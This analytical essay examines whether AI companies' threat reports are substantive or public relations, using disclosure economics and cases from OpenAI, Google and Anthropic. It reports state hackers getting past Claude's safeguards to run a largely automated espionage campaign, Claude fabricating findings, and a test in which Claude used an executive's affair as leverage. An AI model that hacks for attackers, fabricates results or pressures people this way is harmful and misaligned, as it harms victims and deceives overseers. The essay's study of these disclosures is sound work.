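# Are AI companies' publicised safety interventions public relations?

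## What do AI companies announce when they say they have stopped a threat?

A publicised safety intervention is an action that an AI company publicly says it took to prevent harm from its AI. For example, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, closes the accounts of a propaganda network and publishes a case study about them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cuts off a hacker and describes the hacker's methods. Critics call such announcements marketing. Defenders reply that companies are warning governments and security staff about misuse they could have kept quiet. Much of the argument mixes up three questions: whether the company's claim is true, whether its action reduced harm, and whether the company benefited. The answers can easily differ, because a company can truthfully report that it banned a spy, and look good for it, while the spy carries on with another tool.

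### The main kinds

The most detailed announcements are threat reports, in which a company describes people who misused its AI and what it did about them. Most cover several cases, and the people involved ("threat actors" in security jargon) range from government hackers to romance scammers.

In most of these cases, the company bans the accounts involved. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and those were only the ones with enough detail to study. A ban is quick but weak, because the user can open another account under a different name or switch to another company's model. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, yet users there reach it through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. The May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, describes automated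 systems that register accounts in bulk, so that an attacker who loses one account can move to the next.

A company can also refer a user to the police or another authority. Passing on intelligence about a hacking group is fairly routine. Reporting a named individual who seems about to hurt someone is harder, because the company has to judge their intentions from private conversations. Outsiders may learn very little about either kind of referral. Anthropic usually says it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", and readers can't tell from that phrase alone which authority it told about which case.

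Companies also announce that they are holding back or delaying a model because they consider it dangerous, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Such an announcement usually involves no culprit, and it describes a harm that has not happened, from a product that few outsiders can examine.

Some interventions fit none of these descriptions neatly. In the same May edition, Google reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. This one let an intruder with a valid password get around the second login check on a popular administration tool. Google's analysts were highly confident that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, but they did not think it was Google's own model, Gemini, so Google had no account to ban. Google told the software's maker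 about the flaw and wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. A foiled threat is a harmful use that a company says it detected and stopped, wholly or in part, though the company is often guessing how much it stopped.

### Where threat reports came from

AI companies adopted the threat report from security firms, which were publishing research on hacking groups and propaganda networks well before chatbots became popular. In 2022, for example, the security firm Mandiant, now part of Google, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute exposed a pro-China network that was using fake accounts to attack rare-earth mining companies. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also published reports on the covert influence operations it removed, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. In August 2023, Meta attributed the same pro-China network, which researchers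 call Spamouflage, to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement.

OpenAI and Microsoft introduced this kind of announcement to AI with a pair of posts on 14 February 2024. Microsoft's security team, which was already tracking more than 300 hacking and propaganda groups, spotted activity from infrastructure it associated with some of them. It passed the details to OpenAI, which looked for misuse on its own platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reports that the company closed accounts belonging to five groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. Most of their requests were routine. They asked for translations, help with faulty code, background on satellite communications, and text for phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files).

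Neither company claimed to have averted a disaster. OpenAI thought its models gave such groups only "limited, incremental" help. Microsoft wrote in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) that the research had not identified any significant attacks using the models it monitored. It also set out four principles: it would act against threat actors it found on its AI services, notify other AI providers when it saw misuse of theirs, exchange information with others in the field, and tell the public what it had done "as appropriate". OpenAI promised to inform the public "when warranted". Both companies thus left themselves to decide what to publish and when.

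OpenAI then published regularly, issuing collected reports in February, June and October 2025 and again in February 2026. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025. In June 2026 the company published a report on two Chinese operations. Since then it has moved towards shorter disclosures, with a new one every month or two. It reported on scams run from Cambodia in early August and on a pro-Russian think tank later that month, and published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* in October.

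Google now publishes a threat report about once a quarter. Its first analysis came out in January 2025. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) updated it that November, and further editions followed in February, May, September and November 2026. Anthropic publishes less regularly. It released threat reports in March, August and November 2025, the last on an AI-run espionage campaign, and did not release another until September 2026.

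### How investigators identify a culprit

Attribution means working out who is behind an activity. An AI company starts with what the user typed, when, and from where. In OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025), the users wrote their prompts in Chinese and were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. They also promoted a supposedly Turkish consultancy whose English website still had the Chinese characters for "contact us" in a menu. None of these clues proves much alone, since many innocent people also write in Chinese during those hours. The clues are stronger evidence together, and stronger still when something matches evidence from outside the company. In one case from October 2025, OpenAI noted that the email address behind a ChatGPT account had also been used to send phishing messages, according to other researchers.

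Companies attribute threats with varying degrees of specificity. They may say only that an operation "likely originated in China", or that it was "linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement", which still does not say that a particular agency gave the order. Sometimes they leave the question open. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI did not attribute the Russian campaign to a specific actor, though it saw signs of a connection to an organisation that reportedly took over the influence work of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. OpenAI named nobody for the Iranian campaign.

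An indicator of compromise is a technical trace, such as a domain name or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, that lets others check whether the same attacker reached them. If an AI company publishes the web address that a hacker's malware got its instructions from, a hospital's security staff can search their own network records for it instead of relying on the company's word. If they find it, they probably have an intruder, and they can block the address either way. Influence operations leave similar traces, such as a website, an account name or an odd phrase that keeps reappearing.

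### One case, step by step

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published on 25 February, describes a ChatGPT user whom the company linked to Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI does not explain how it first noticed the account, so a reader cannot tell whether it found the user through its own monitoring or through a tip from someone else. AI companies rely on both. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic lists its own detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as the ways it finds misuse.

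In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. The draft plan had six parts:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about Takaichi;
- attacking her stance on immigration, partly through complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents;
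- stirring up anger over the cost of living;
- accusing her of far-right leanings;
- directing anger at American tariffs, to draw attention away from relations with China;
- spreading cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, but at the end of October the same user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish the text. The report covered five of the plan's six parts, leaving out Inner Mongolia. OpenAI concluded that the operation had gone ahead without its model. It records no refusal of the editing request, and it states that the user did use ChatGPT to edit periodic reports of this kind. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) is therefore accurate about the planning but omits ChatGPT's help with editing the reports.

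In the status report, the user also said the campaign had launched a set of hashtags, one of which translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched public websites and found small numbers of posts using it, starting in late October, on X, the blogging service Blogspot and Pixiv, a site popular with Japanese artists. The hashtag appeared beside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right ties and about American tariffs, both themes from the plan. Many of the accounts were created in late October. One older X account linked the campaign to the user's other work. Its only activity before it started using the hashtag in November was a burst of replies in January attacking a Chinese dissident and a human-rights group, and the user had described operations against both.

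This is decent evidence that the campaign existed. The hashtag was rare and its Japanese slightly unnatural (a more idiomatic version appeared in November), so coincidence is unlikely. The evidence for the wider story is weaker. The user's reports mentioned 300 operators in a single province and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms, but those figures come from an official who was presumably reporting results to superiors and had every reason to inflate them. OpenAI said it could not prove or disprove all the user's claims. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* went a little further, saying the campaign "likely" ran on Chinese AI models. OpenAI wrote only that the posts did not appear to come from its own models, and that it could not confirm the user's claim to have experimented with Chinese ones.

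The ban is the only action OpenAI records in the case, and it probably did little to reduce harm. The campaign had already launched, and hardly anyone saw it. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, most of the posts on X and Pixiv drew no response, and the most popular meme on Pixiv reached 108 views. By the user's own count, social media platforms had taken down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, which probably did more damage than losing a chatbot. Outsiders did learn from the memo how such an operation plans its work and reports on itself. Social networks do not normally see such documents.

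### Why the companies say they publish

AI companies most often say they announce these cases because other people can use the information. Microsoft wanted to expose attackers' early moves while they were still minor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) argues that what an AI company learns is especially valuable to the hosting firms and software developers that attackers rely on, the social networks where the material ends up, and independent researchers. Anthropic stresses timing. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, the company says social networks can catch an influence operation once its posts are circulating, whereas "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built." It also appeals to duty, writing in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it has "a responsibility to disclose" malicious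 misuse of its services.

The Japan case gives some support to the information-sharing argument. OpenAI's investigators noticed that the campaign often used Blogspot and Pixiv, and compared this with what Meta had published about Spamouflage in 2023, including a public file of indicators. Meta's disclosure was still helping OpenAI more than two years later because it contained specifics. OpenAI could not have made the comparison if Meta had said only that it had removed a Chinese network.

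OpenAI gives a political reason as well. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), its case study on users with apparent ties to Chinese government bodies, opens with the company's submission to the US government on AI policy and its case for "democratic AI". By June 2026, in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, the company was presenting its disclosures as a defence against "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". One of the two campaigns in that report blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other was connected to accounts falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI was therefore investigating attacks on its own reputation and on the data centres its business needs. It found that neither campaign had attracted much of an audience, but argued that both still mattered because of what they revealed about Chinese intentions.

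## When is a safety announcement public relations, and what does a company gain from it?

OpenAI had something to gain from exposing campaigns against its reputation and its data centres, but that doesn't make the campaigns less real. People who dismiss a safety announcement as public relations may mean that the company published it for selfish reasons, that it makes the company look good, or that it contains little true and usable information. These are separate claims about motive, function and content, and proving one usually doesn't prove the others.

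Motive is the hardest to establish. The investigators who write a threat report may want to warn their counterparts elsewhere, while the communications staff who approve it want good headlines, and it isn't obvious whose motive counts as the company's. Function is easier to study, because anyone can read the statements. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analyses how the wording of leading AI companies' public safety documents establishes authority, responsibility and legitimacy. Work like this can show that a company is presenting itself as the natural judge of what is safe, but somebody has to check the content of its statements to find out whether it really banned the hacker it says it banned.

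A safety announcement is promotional if it improves a company's image without giving outsiders much they can check or use. It is substantive if it gives them such information or commits the company to something. OpenAI's account of the campaign against Sanae Takaichi was fairly substantive by this test, since it included a rare hashtag that anyone could search for, which was useful to other investigators. It also brought OpenAI good publicity through a headline about ChatGPT refusing to help.

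The fact that a company benefited from a safety announcement is little help in judging how good its safety work is. If a company with excellent monitoring and a company with poor monitoring each catch a hacker and tell the press, both get good coverage, so we can't use the coverage to tell them apart. Knowing what a company gains is still useful, because we can use it to guess what the company would be tempted to leave out. For example, a company that wants to look vigilant has little reason to write about the hackers it missed.

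### Greenwashing, ethics-washing and safetywashing

Critics of AI companies borrowed much of their vocabulary from environmentalists. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) built an economic model of corporate environmental claims. They defined greenwashing as selective disclosure, in which a company publishes good news about its environmental or social record and leaves out the bad, creating too favourable an image without lying. One of their examples is the cruise company Royal Caribbean, which promoted its advanced wastewater treatment when only 3 of its 26 ships had it. Those ships sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

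Another example comes from a US government programme that let electricity companies report their cuts in greenhouse gases. Between 1995 and 2003, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose. The rules let a company report its successful projects without disclosing its total emissions. Companies that stayed out reduced their emissions over the same period.

*Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, applied the idea to AI. It proposed the word for misleadingly portraying oneself or one's projects as more "alignment-friendly" than they are. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. One target was a start-up that was training AI to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". People now use the word more broadly, for presenting a company or its work as safer than it is. A commenter on the post remembered hearing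 the word from people in AI ethics in 2018.

The post is less critical than the word suggests. It opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on the butterflies and many millions on advertisements about them. It then discusses hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. The signs save hotels money on laundry, but the post's author guesses that they also help the environment a little, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care about it.

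Ethics-washing concerns principles more than facts. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) use the term for cases where ethics becomes a reputational asset and stops being a binding constraint. They counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website. In 2024, the peak year, the articles used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" or related words seven times. This suggests that OpenAI preferred to associate itself with the word "safety", but it doesn't show whether the company's safety work was any good.

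In *Beware corporate 'machinewashing' of AI* (2018), Obradovich, Powers and colleagues used the other term, "machinewashing", for campaigns that create "the surface illusion of positive change without the verifiable reality". They pointed to Google's seven AI principles, a Microsoft book about "human-centered" AI, and an ethics panel at the German software company SAP whose members included a theologian. A threat report is more like the cruise line's boast than a list of principles, because it consists of particular facts. Every one of those facts may be true, and the problem is what the company chose to leave out.

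Some people object to the whole idea of safetywashing. Outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but people don't agree on how to measure an AI company's safety, or even on which dangers matter most. A researcher who stops chatbots from producing hateful text may sincerely call that AI safety, while someone who worries mainly about human extinction may call it a distraction. The accusation of safetywashing then becomes a way to attack anyone with different priorities.

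This is a fair objection to sweeping verdicts on a company, but a much weaker one to criticism of particular claims. A company's claim that it closed an account is either true or false. If it publicises the attacks it stopped but withholds its record of attacks it missed, it is disclosing selectively, whatever anyone thinks about extinction. Companies and critics can also avoid much confusion by naming the danger they mean, such as biological weapons or biased answers, instead of talking about safety in general. Even with an agreed measure, companies can still give the wrong impression, as the electricity companies did.

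### What a company stands to gain

The most obvious gain is customers' trust. A bank about to offer its clients a chatbot wants to know that the supplier watches for abuse. Obradovich and colleagues emphasise this gain: they saw technology giants trying to convince a worried public of their good intentions. But reassurance can backfire. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that the Anthropic chief executive's constant talk of AI's safety problem is itself a problem. An airline that kept bringing up crashes would probably frighten its passengers.

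An announcement can also advertise how powerful a model is. The technology outlet LeiTech makes this charge about a test in which Anthropic's Claude identified an executive's affair as leverage and sent him a carefully worded email. LeiTech argues that "perceived danger has become proof of capability", citing the lack of public backlash or regulatory action after such reports. That suggests the reports did Anthropic little harm, but it doesn't show that they won any customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has similarly accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing".

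Other critics care more about influence on regulation. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are meant to restrain. A company can also use the same record of foiled threats to argue against new rules, on the grounds that it already polices itself well enough. Wilfley and colleagues describe a less direct influence, in which a leading developer's choice of words helps determine which risks get attention and whose expertise counts.

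A safety announcement can also make a company look better than its rivals. When Google reported the planned mass attack described earlier, it added that the criminals had probably not used Gemini. Investigators need that information, but it also reflects well on Google. A company that publishes bans draws attention to a power that the makers of downloadable models lack, since they have no account to close once a user is running a private copy.

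In Lyon and Maxwell's model, managers aim their disclosures at investors and disclose whatever will raise the share price, on which their own pay may depend. Investors in an AI company also have reason to welcome signs that it has misuse under control, because misuse can lead to expensive lawsuits and bans.

These gains can conflict. An announcement that impresses a software buyer with a model's hacking skill may alarm a regulator or an insurer. A critic who says only that an announcement "was good for the company" leaves out whom it was meant to impress and with what.

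### Why silence should look bad, and often doesn't

In economic theory, companies can do best by disclosing even bad news. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not lie about them, perhaps because the law forbids it. If revealing the facts costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer should assume the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Sanford Grossman reached the same conclusion that year.

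Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, explain how disclosure spreads from the best seller down, a process economists call unravelling. Imagine five sellers whose products are worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. If nobody discloses anything, buyers will pay the average, 6. The seller whose product is worth 10 would be underpaid, so it publishes proof of its quality. Buyers now know that the undisclosed products are worth only 5 on average, so the seller whose product is worth 8 publishes too. The average falls to 4, the next seller publishes, and so on until only the worst seller hasn't disclosed and buyers know its product is the worst.

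The argument that AI companies will voluntarily disclose their failures depends on strong assumptions, several of which look doubtful here. If it held, the company with the best record would publish its failures along with its successes, and the next best would follow. Readers would then take any omission as a sign of failure, so they wouldn't need to wonder what a threat report left out.

Disclosure can be expensive. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises a 1983 result by Robert Verrecchia that when disclosure has a fixed cost, only firms above some threshold disclose, and the threshold rises with the cost. Suppose each of the five sellers has to pay 1.5 to publish. Once only the sellers with the 4 and the 2 are silent, buyers will pay 3 for either item. Publishing would raise the price of the 4 by only 1, so its seller stays silent. At a cost of 2.5, the seller with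 the 6 stays silent too. The equivalent for an AI company is the risk that a detailed account of how it caught one hacker could teach others what to avoid.

Readers may also not know whether the company has bad news to hide. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even facts whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings. One answer is that some managers are silent because they have no news. Outsiders can't tell them from those with bad news, who can therefore hide it by staying silent.

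Companies can have a reason to stay ignorant of their products' failures. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish everything it learned. Similarly, an AI company that never measures how much misuse it misses has no embarrassing figure to withhold. A whole industry may also have a reason to keep quiet. Dranove and Jin cite cigarette makers, who were reluctant to discuss the long-term harm of smoking even if their own brand was less harmful, because the subject put people off cigarettes altogether. Even the most careful AI company might be reluctant to publicise how much misuse gets through for the same reason.

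Finally, the theory assumes that readers are suspicious of silence, and people are often not suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player held private information and could either reveal it to another player or withhold it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others failed to infer that withheld news was bad unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of threat reports get hardly any such feedback, since they rarely learn what a company left out.

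### Two firms with ten good stories each

A company can hide a lot by choosing which cases to report. Suppose two AI firms each have 100 misuse campaigns running on their models over a year, and each writes a threat report about its ten best cases.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns on its platform | 100 | 100 |
| Campaigns it stops | 90 | 30 |
| Campaigns it misses | 10 | 70 |
| Cases it publishes | 10 | 10 |

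Readers see only the last row. Both reports might feature a spy, a ransomware gang and a ring of romance scammers, and both might be entirely true. Firm A's ten cases may be slightly more dramatic because it has more to choose from, but nobody could infer the figures of 90 and 30 from two sets of ten good stories.

Readers don't know the total number of campaigns on each firm's platform, which they need in order to judge the firm's successes. It would help a little if the firms published how many campaigns they stopped, since 90 looks better than 30. But a third firm that stopped 90 campaigns out of 1,000 would look as good as Firm A, while missing more than nine-tenths of the campaigns on its platform.

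In Grossman and Milgrom's models, Firm A would announce that it stops 90% of campaigns, and Firm B's silence would reveal that it stops a smaller share. Firm A can't do that because it doesn't know the figure. It can count the campaigns it caught, but it learns of the ones it missed only if a victim, a journalist or another company reports them. Firm B may sincerely believe that it stops nearly everything, because it has seen only the 30. A firm could roughly estimate the share it catches by hiring testers to run mock campaigns, though real criminals may behave differently.

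### What happens when somebody checks

Companies might disclose more if they expected someone to expose what they hide. Lyon and Maxwell examined this possibility using a model of a firm with two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly. The manager may learn the results early and decides which to publish. If the firm announces a success and says nothing about its other activity, an activist may investigate, and the firm faces a penalty if the activist finds a failure it was hiding.

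The activist here punishes hypocrisy, and leaves alone a firm that fails but doesn't boast. Lyon and Maxwell thought real campaigners behaved this way. Activists denounced BP, which advertised its efforts on global warming, but gave less attention to Exxon, which was loudly sceptical about climate change.

The firm's choice depends on the expected penalty, which is the chance of exposure multiplied by the size of the punishment. If there is no penalty, a firm with one success and one failure always announces only the success. The expected penalty is certain to prevent this only if it is at least as large as the difference in value between a success and a failure. If that difference is 10 and the chance of exposure is one in five, the punishment must be at least 50.

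With smaller penalties, the firm's reputation matters in an unexpected way:

- A firm with a poor reputation tells everything. Its success is a pleasant surprise, and people had assumed the failure anyway.
- A firm with a middling reputation is the one that greenwashes, because it has something to gain from the success and something to lose from the failure.
- A firm with an excellent reputation says nothing at all. People already expected the success, so announcing it isn't worth the risk.

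Tougher checking always reduces greenwash in this model, but it also makes some good firms "clam up". Firms with good expected records and patchy knowledge of their own results are the most likely to do so. Suppose the penalty is high enough to end greenwash, and a firm has an even chance of learning how each activity turned out. With one success and one failure to report, it will stay silent if outsiders gave each activity more than a two-thirds chance of success. Better-informed firms find it harder to get away with silence, because fewer people will believe that they didn't know their results. Lyon and Maxwell therefore saw a case for policies that encourage firms to monitor their own environmental impact.

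If critics of AI companies scorn every threat report equally, a careful company may decide that publishing isn't worth the trouble, and security staff elsewhere will lose the information. Critics would do better to save their scorn for companies that publicise their successes while hiding known failures.

Evidence from real companies gives some support to the idea that scrutiny discourages selective disclosure. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied 4,750 public companies with headquarters in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007, and looked for those that published many unimportant environmental figures while omitting the important ones. The worst polluters did this less than cleaner companies, although they had the most to hide. Marquis and colleagues think this is because regulators and campaigners watch heavy polluters more closely. The pattern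 was especially strong in countries with many environmental groups or well-protected civil liberties.

AI companies get plenty of attention, but it may not affect them as it does polluters. Campaigners can often identify a heavy polluter without relying on its report. Hardly anyone outside an AI company can see how much its models are misused, so outsiders don't know which companies to watch or what their reports leave out.

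### Claims that are expensive to fake

All of this assumes that outsiders can verify whatever a company chooses to reveal. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, notes that many studies assume the opposite, that nobody will believe an announcement unless a costly signal comes with it. A costly signal is an act that a company without the claimed quality would find too expensive or risky to imitate. In Michael Spence's classic 1973 account, talented workers buy more schooling to prove their talent to employers, which works if studying is harder for the less talented. A car warranty works similarly, because the maker of an unreliable car would have to pay for far more repairs.

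An expensive safety measure is evidence that a company is careful only if careless companies are less likely to take it. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a company gains 10 if people believe it is careful. A glossy safety campaign costs 5 whether or not the company is careful, so both kinds of company run one and the public can't tell them apart. Now suppose that a company can let outside inspectors publish whatever they find. A careful company loses 3 by agreeing, in staff time and minor embarrassment, while a careless one loses 20 because the inspectors find much more. Only the careful company comes out ahead, so its agreement is evidence that it is careful.

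Ten success stories are a weak signal by this standard, since Firm B can publish them about as easily as Firm A. Adverse disclosure, in which a company publishes facts that damage its own image or interests, looks more promising. But if LeiTech is right that buyers treat danger as proof of power, a company that admits to having built a dangerous model may lose nothing by it. An admission of negligence, such as that its monitoring overlooked a fraud ring for six months, would be harder to turn into an advertisement.

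A safety promise is a credible signal only if breaking it would hurt the company, because even a careless company can easily make a promise that it is free to drop later. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the largest of them had weakened key commitments as their models became more powerful.

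## Was Anthropic's report of an AI-run spying campaign useful intelligence or advertising?

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that spies had used Claude to break into other organisations' computer networks. Many security researchers treated the announcement as an advertisement, although such an admission ought to embarrass a company and should therefore be more believable than a list of successes. Some of the researchers' objections are much better than others.

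### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the longer of the company's two accounts, describes a group that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002 and believed was working for the Chinese state. In mid-September the company noticed that the group had got past Claude's safeguards and was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers had got into "a handful" of them.

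Hackers had been asking chatbots for help for some time, but Anthropic thought this operation was new because Claude did most of the hacking itself. A human operator chose a target, and Claude then surveyed its systems, looked for weaknesses, exploited them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy agency. People approved the first break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. In a blog post about the operation, Anthropic said people intervened at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per hacking campaign, and it estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

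Anthropic admits in the full report that Claude was an unreliable hacker. It "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", as when it claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic only partly stopped the campaign. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress under oath in December that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). By then the hackers had stolen data, and Anthropic saw signs that they had handed their access to other teams. Closing a Claude account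 does not remove an intruder from a victim's network, so much depended on the warnings Anthropic sent to the affected organisations.

The blog post also originally overstated the speed of the attack, putting it at "thousands of requests per second". The next day Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is slower by a factor of hundreds or more. But the wrong figure had already spread. In SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, Mike Bell, founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, repeated it and wondered how the hackers had paid for so much traffic. Journalists also introduced errors. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations, when Anthropic had said only that it targeted about that many.

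### Nothing to search for

Security staff complained that they couldn't act on the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that it had no indicators of compromise and that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote. The Stack, a technology news site, collected similar reactions. A consultant who posts as Kostas T scored the report "90% Flex 10% Value". A specialist known as djnn listed what such reports normally include, such as domain names, file fingerprints, phishing emails and the attackers' tools. Anthropic mentioned network scanners and password crackers but didn't name any.

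Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had chosen not to publish indicators but had shared them with technology firms, research labs and others that had signed information-sharing agreements. Graham told Congress much the same and added that the recipients included rival AI labs.

That reply answers about half of the complaint. A public list tells hackers which servers to abandon, and the firms best placed to act may already have had it. But hospitals without an agreement and people who wanted to check the story got nothing. The reply also doesn't explain why the tool names were missing, since the hackers already knew which tools they were using. Anthropic may have worried that naming the tools would help imitators, though it described them as standard open-source ones.

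The security firm Volexity had been more specific when it reported, five weeks before Anthropic's report, that a suspected China-linked group was using AI. The Stack noted that Volexity published technical traces and explained its reasoning, which was based partly on "nonsensical decisions" that a human hacker would be unlikely to make.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to intervene and where the model failed. Seven months later, Anthropic supplied a little of this in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which disclosed that the group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and used 30 recognised attack techniques. The paper still didn't name the tools or describe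 the failures in any detail.

### Why Anthropic blamed China

In its blog post, Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but neither the post nor the full report gave reasons. Bell thought the claim needed more explanation because attribution is hard and no government had publicly backed Anthropic's conclusion.

The reasons for attributing the campaign to China came out afterwards. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they took lunch breaks, and cited technical evidence from the network they had used to disguise themselves. Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't reveal.

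The working hours are the weakest of these clues, since millions of people keep them and an impostor could copy them. The overlap with known infrastructure would be much better evidence, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for it.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model over a private one. She suspected that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. This seems unlikely if Graham was right that the group went to great lengths to hide. He thought they wanted the best technology available, and that it was American. State-linked hackers had already used another American system, ChatGPT, as 2024 reports from OpenAI and Microsoft show.

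### 80 to 90% of what?

Anthropic's best-known number has no clear unit. The company applied it to "tactical operations" in its report, "the campaign" in its blog post and "campaign tasks" in Graham's written testimony. It said it based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not say what it had counted.

Claude's share of the work depends on how it is measured. The report includes two examples of a stage in the attack. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for 2 to 10 minutes; in the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for 5 to 20 minutes. Measured by time, Claude did around 95% of the work in both, which is more than Anthropic claimed. But those times leave out the work people did beforehand to build the software framework that gave Claude its tasks and connected it to hacking tools. "The hardest part of this entire system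 was building this framework," Klein said. Counting that labour would raise the human share, perhaps by a lot.

Klein was more careful in conversation than Anthropic had been in print. The company had announced a large-scale attack "without substantial human intervention", but Klein told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and that Claude had to wait for a person to review its findings before going further. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the attack "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which is probably the best short description of it. At the hearing, however, one of the chairmen spoke of attacks with "little to no human interaction". An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations called the attack "the dawn of a new era" for AI agents, but stressed that people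 were checking the agents' work and redirecting them.

Some researchers doubted that the automation was possible. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, who asked why models would obey attackers 90% of the time while everyone else had to put up with "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". One reply is that researchers at New York University had already built a similar framework that year, using a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Attackers can also tolerate many useless responses from a model if some of its attempts work.

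In the same article, Ars Technica asked what good automation was when so few of the attacks succeeded. VentureBeat, which interviewed Klein, reported that four organisations were breached, or 13% of the targets. But a low success rate can still be worthwhile for an attacker who needs far fewer staff. Anthropic preliminarily estimated that Claude let one operator do the work of a ten-person team. If, to use an invented figure, a team of ten people had breached eight of the 30 targets, it would have doubled the number of victims with ten times the staff. Ars Technica's question is still a good one, because neither Anthropic nor anyone else has measured how a human team would have done against the same targets.

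### "It is marketing"

heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, a British security consultant, calling the report "a marketing stunt". In *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, Jones (2025) suggested that the hackers' preference for Claude over a Chinese model such as DeepSeek advertised Anthropic's technical lead, and that the disclosure let the company play "the playground safety captain".

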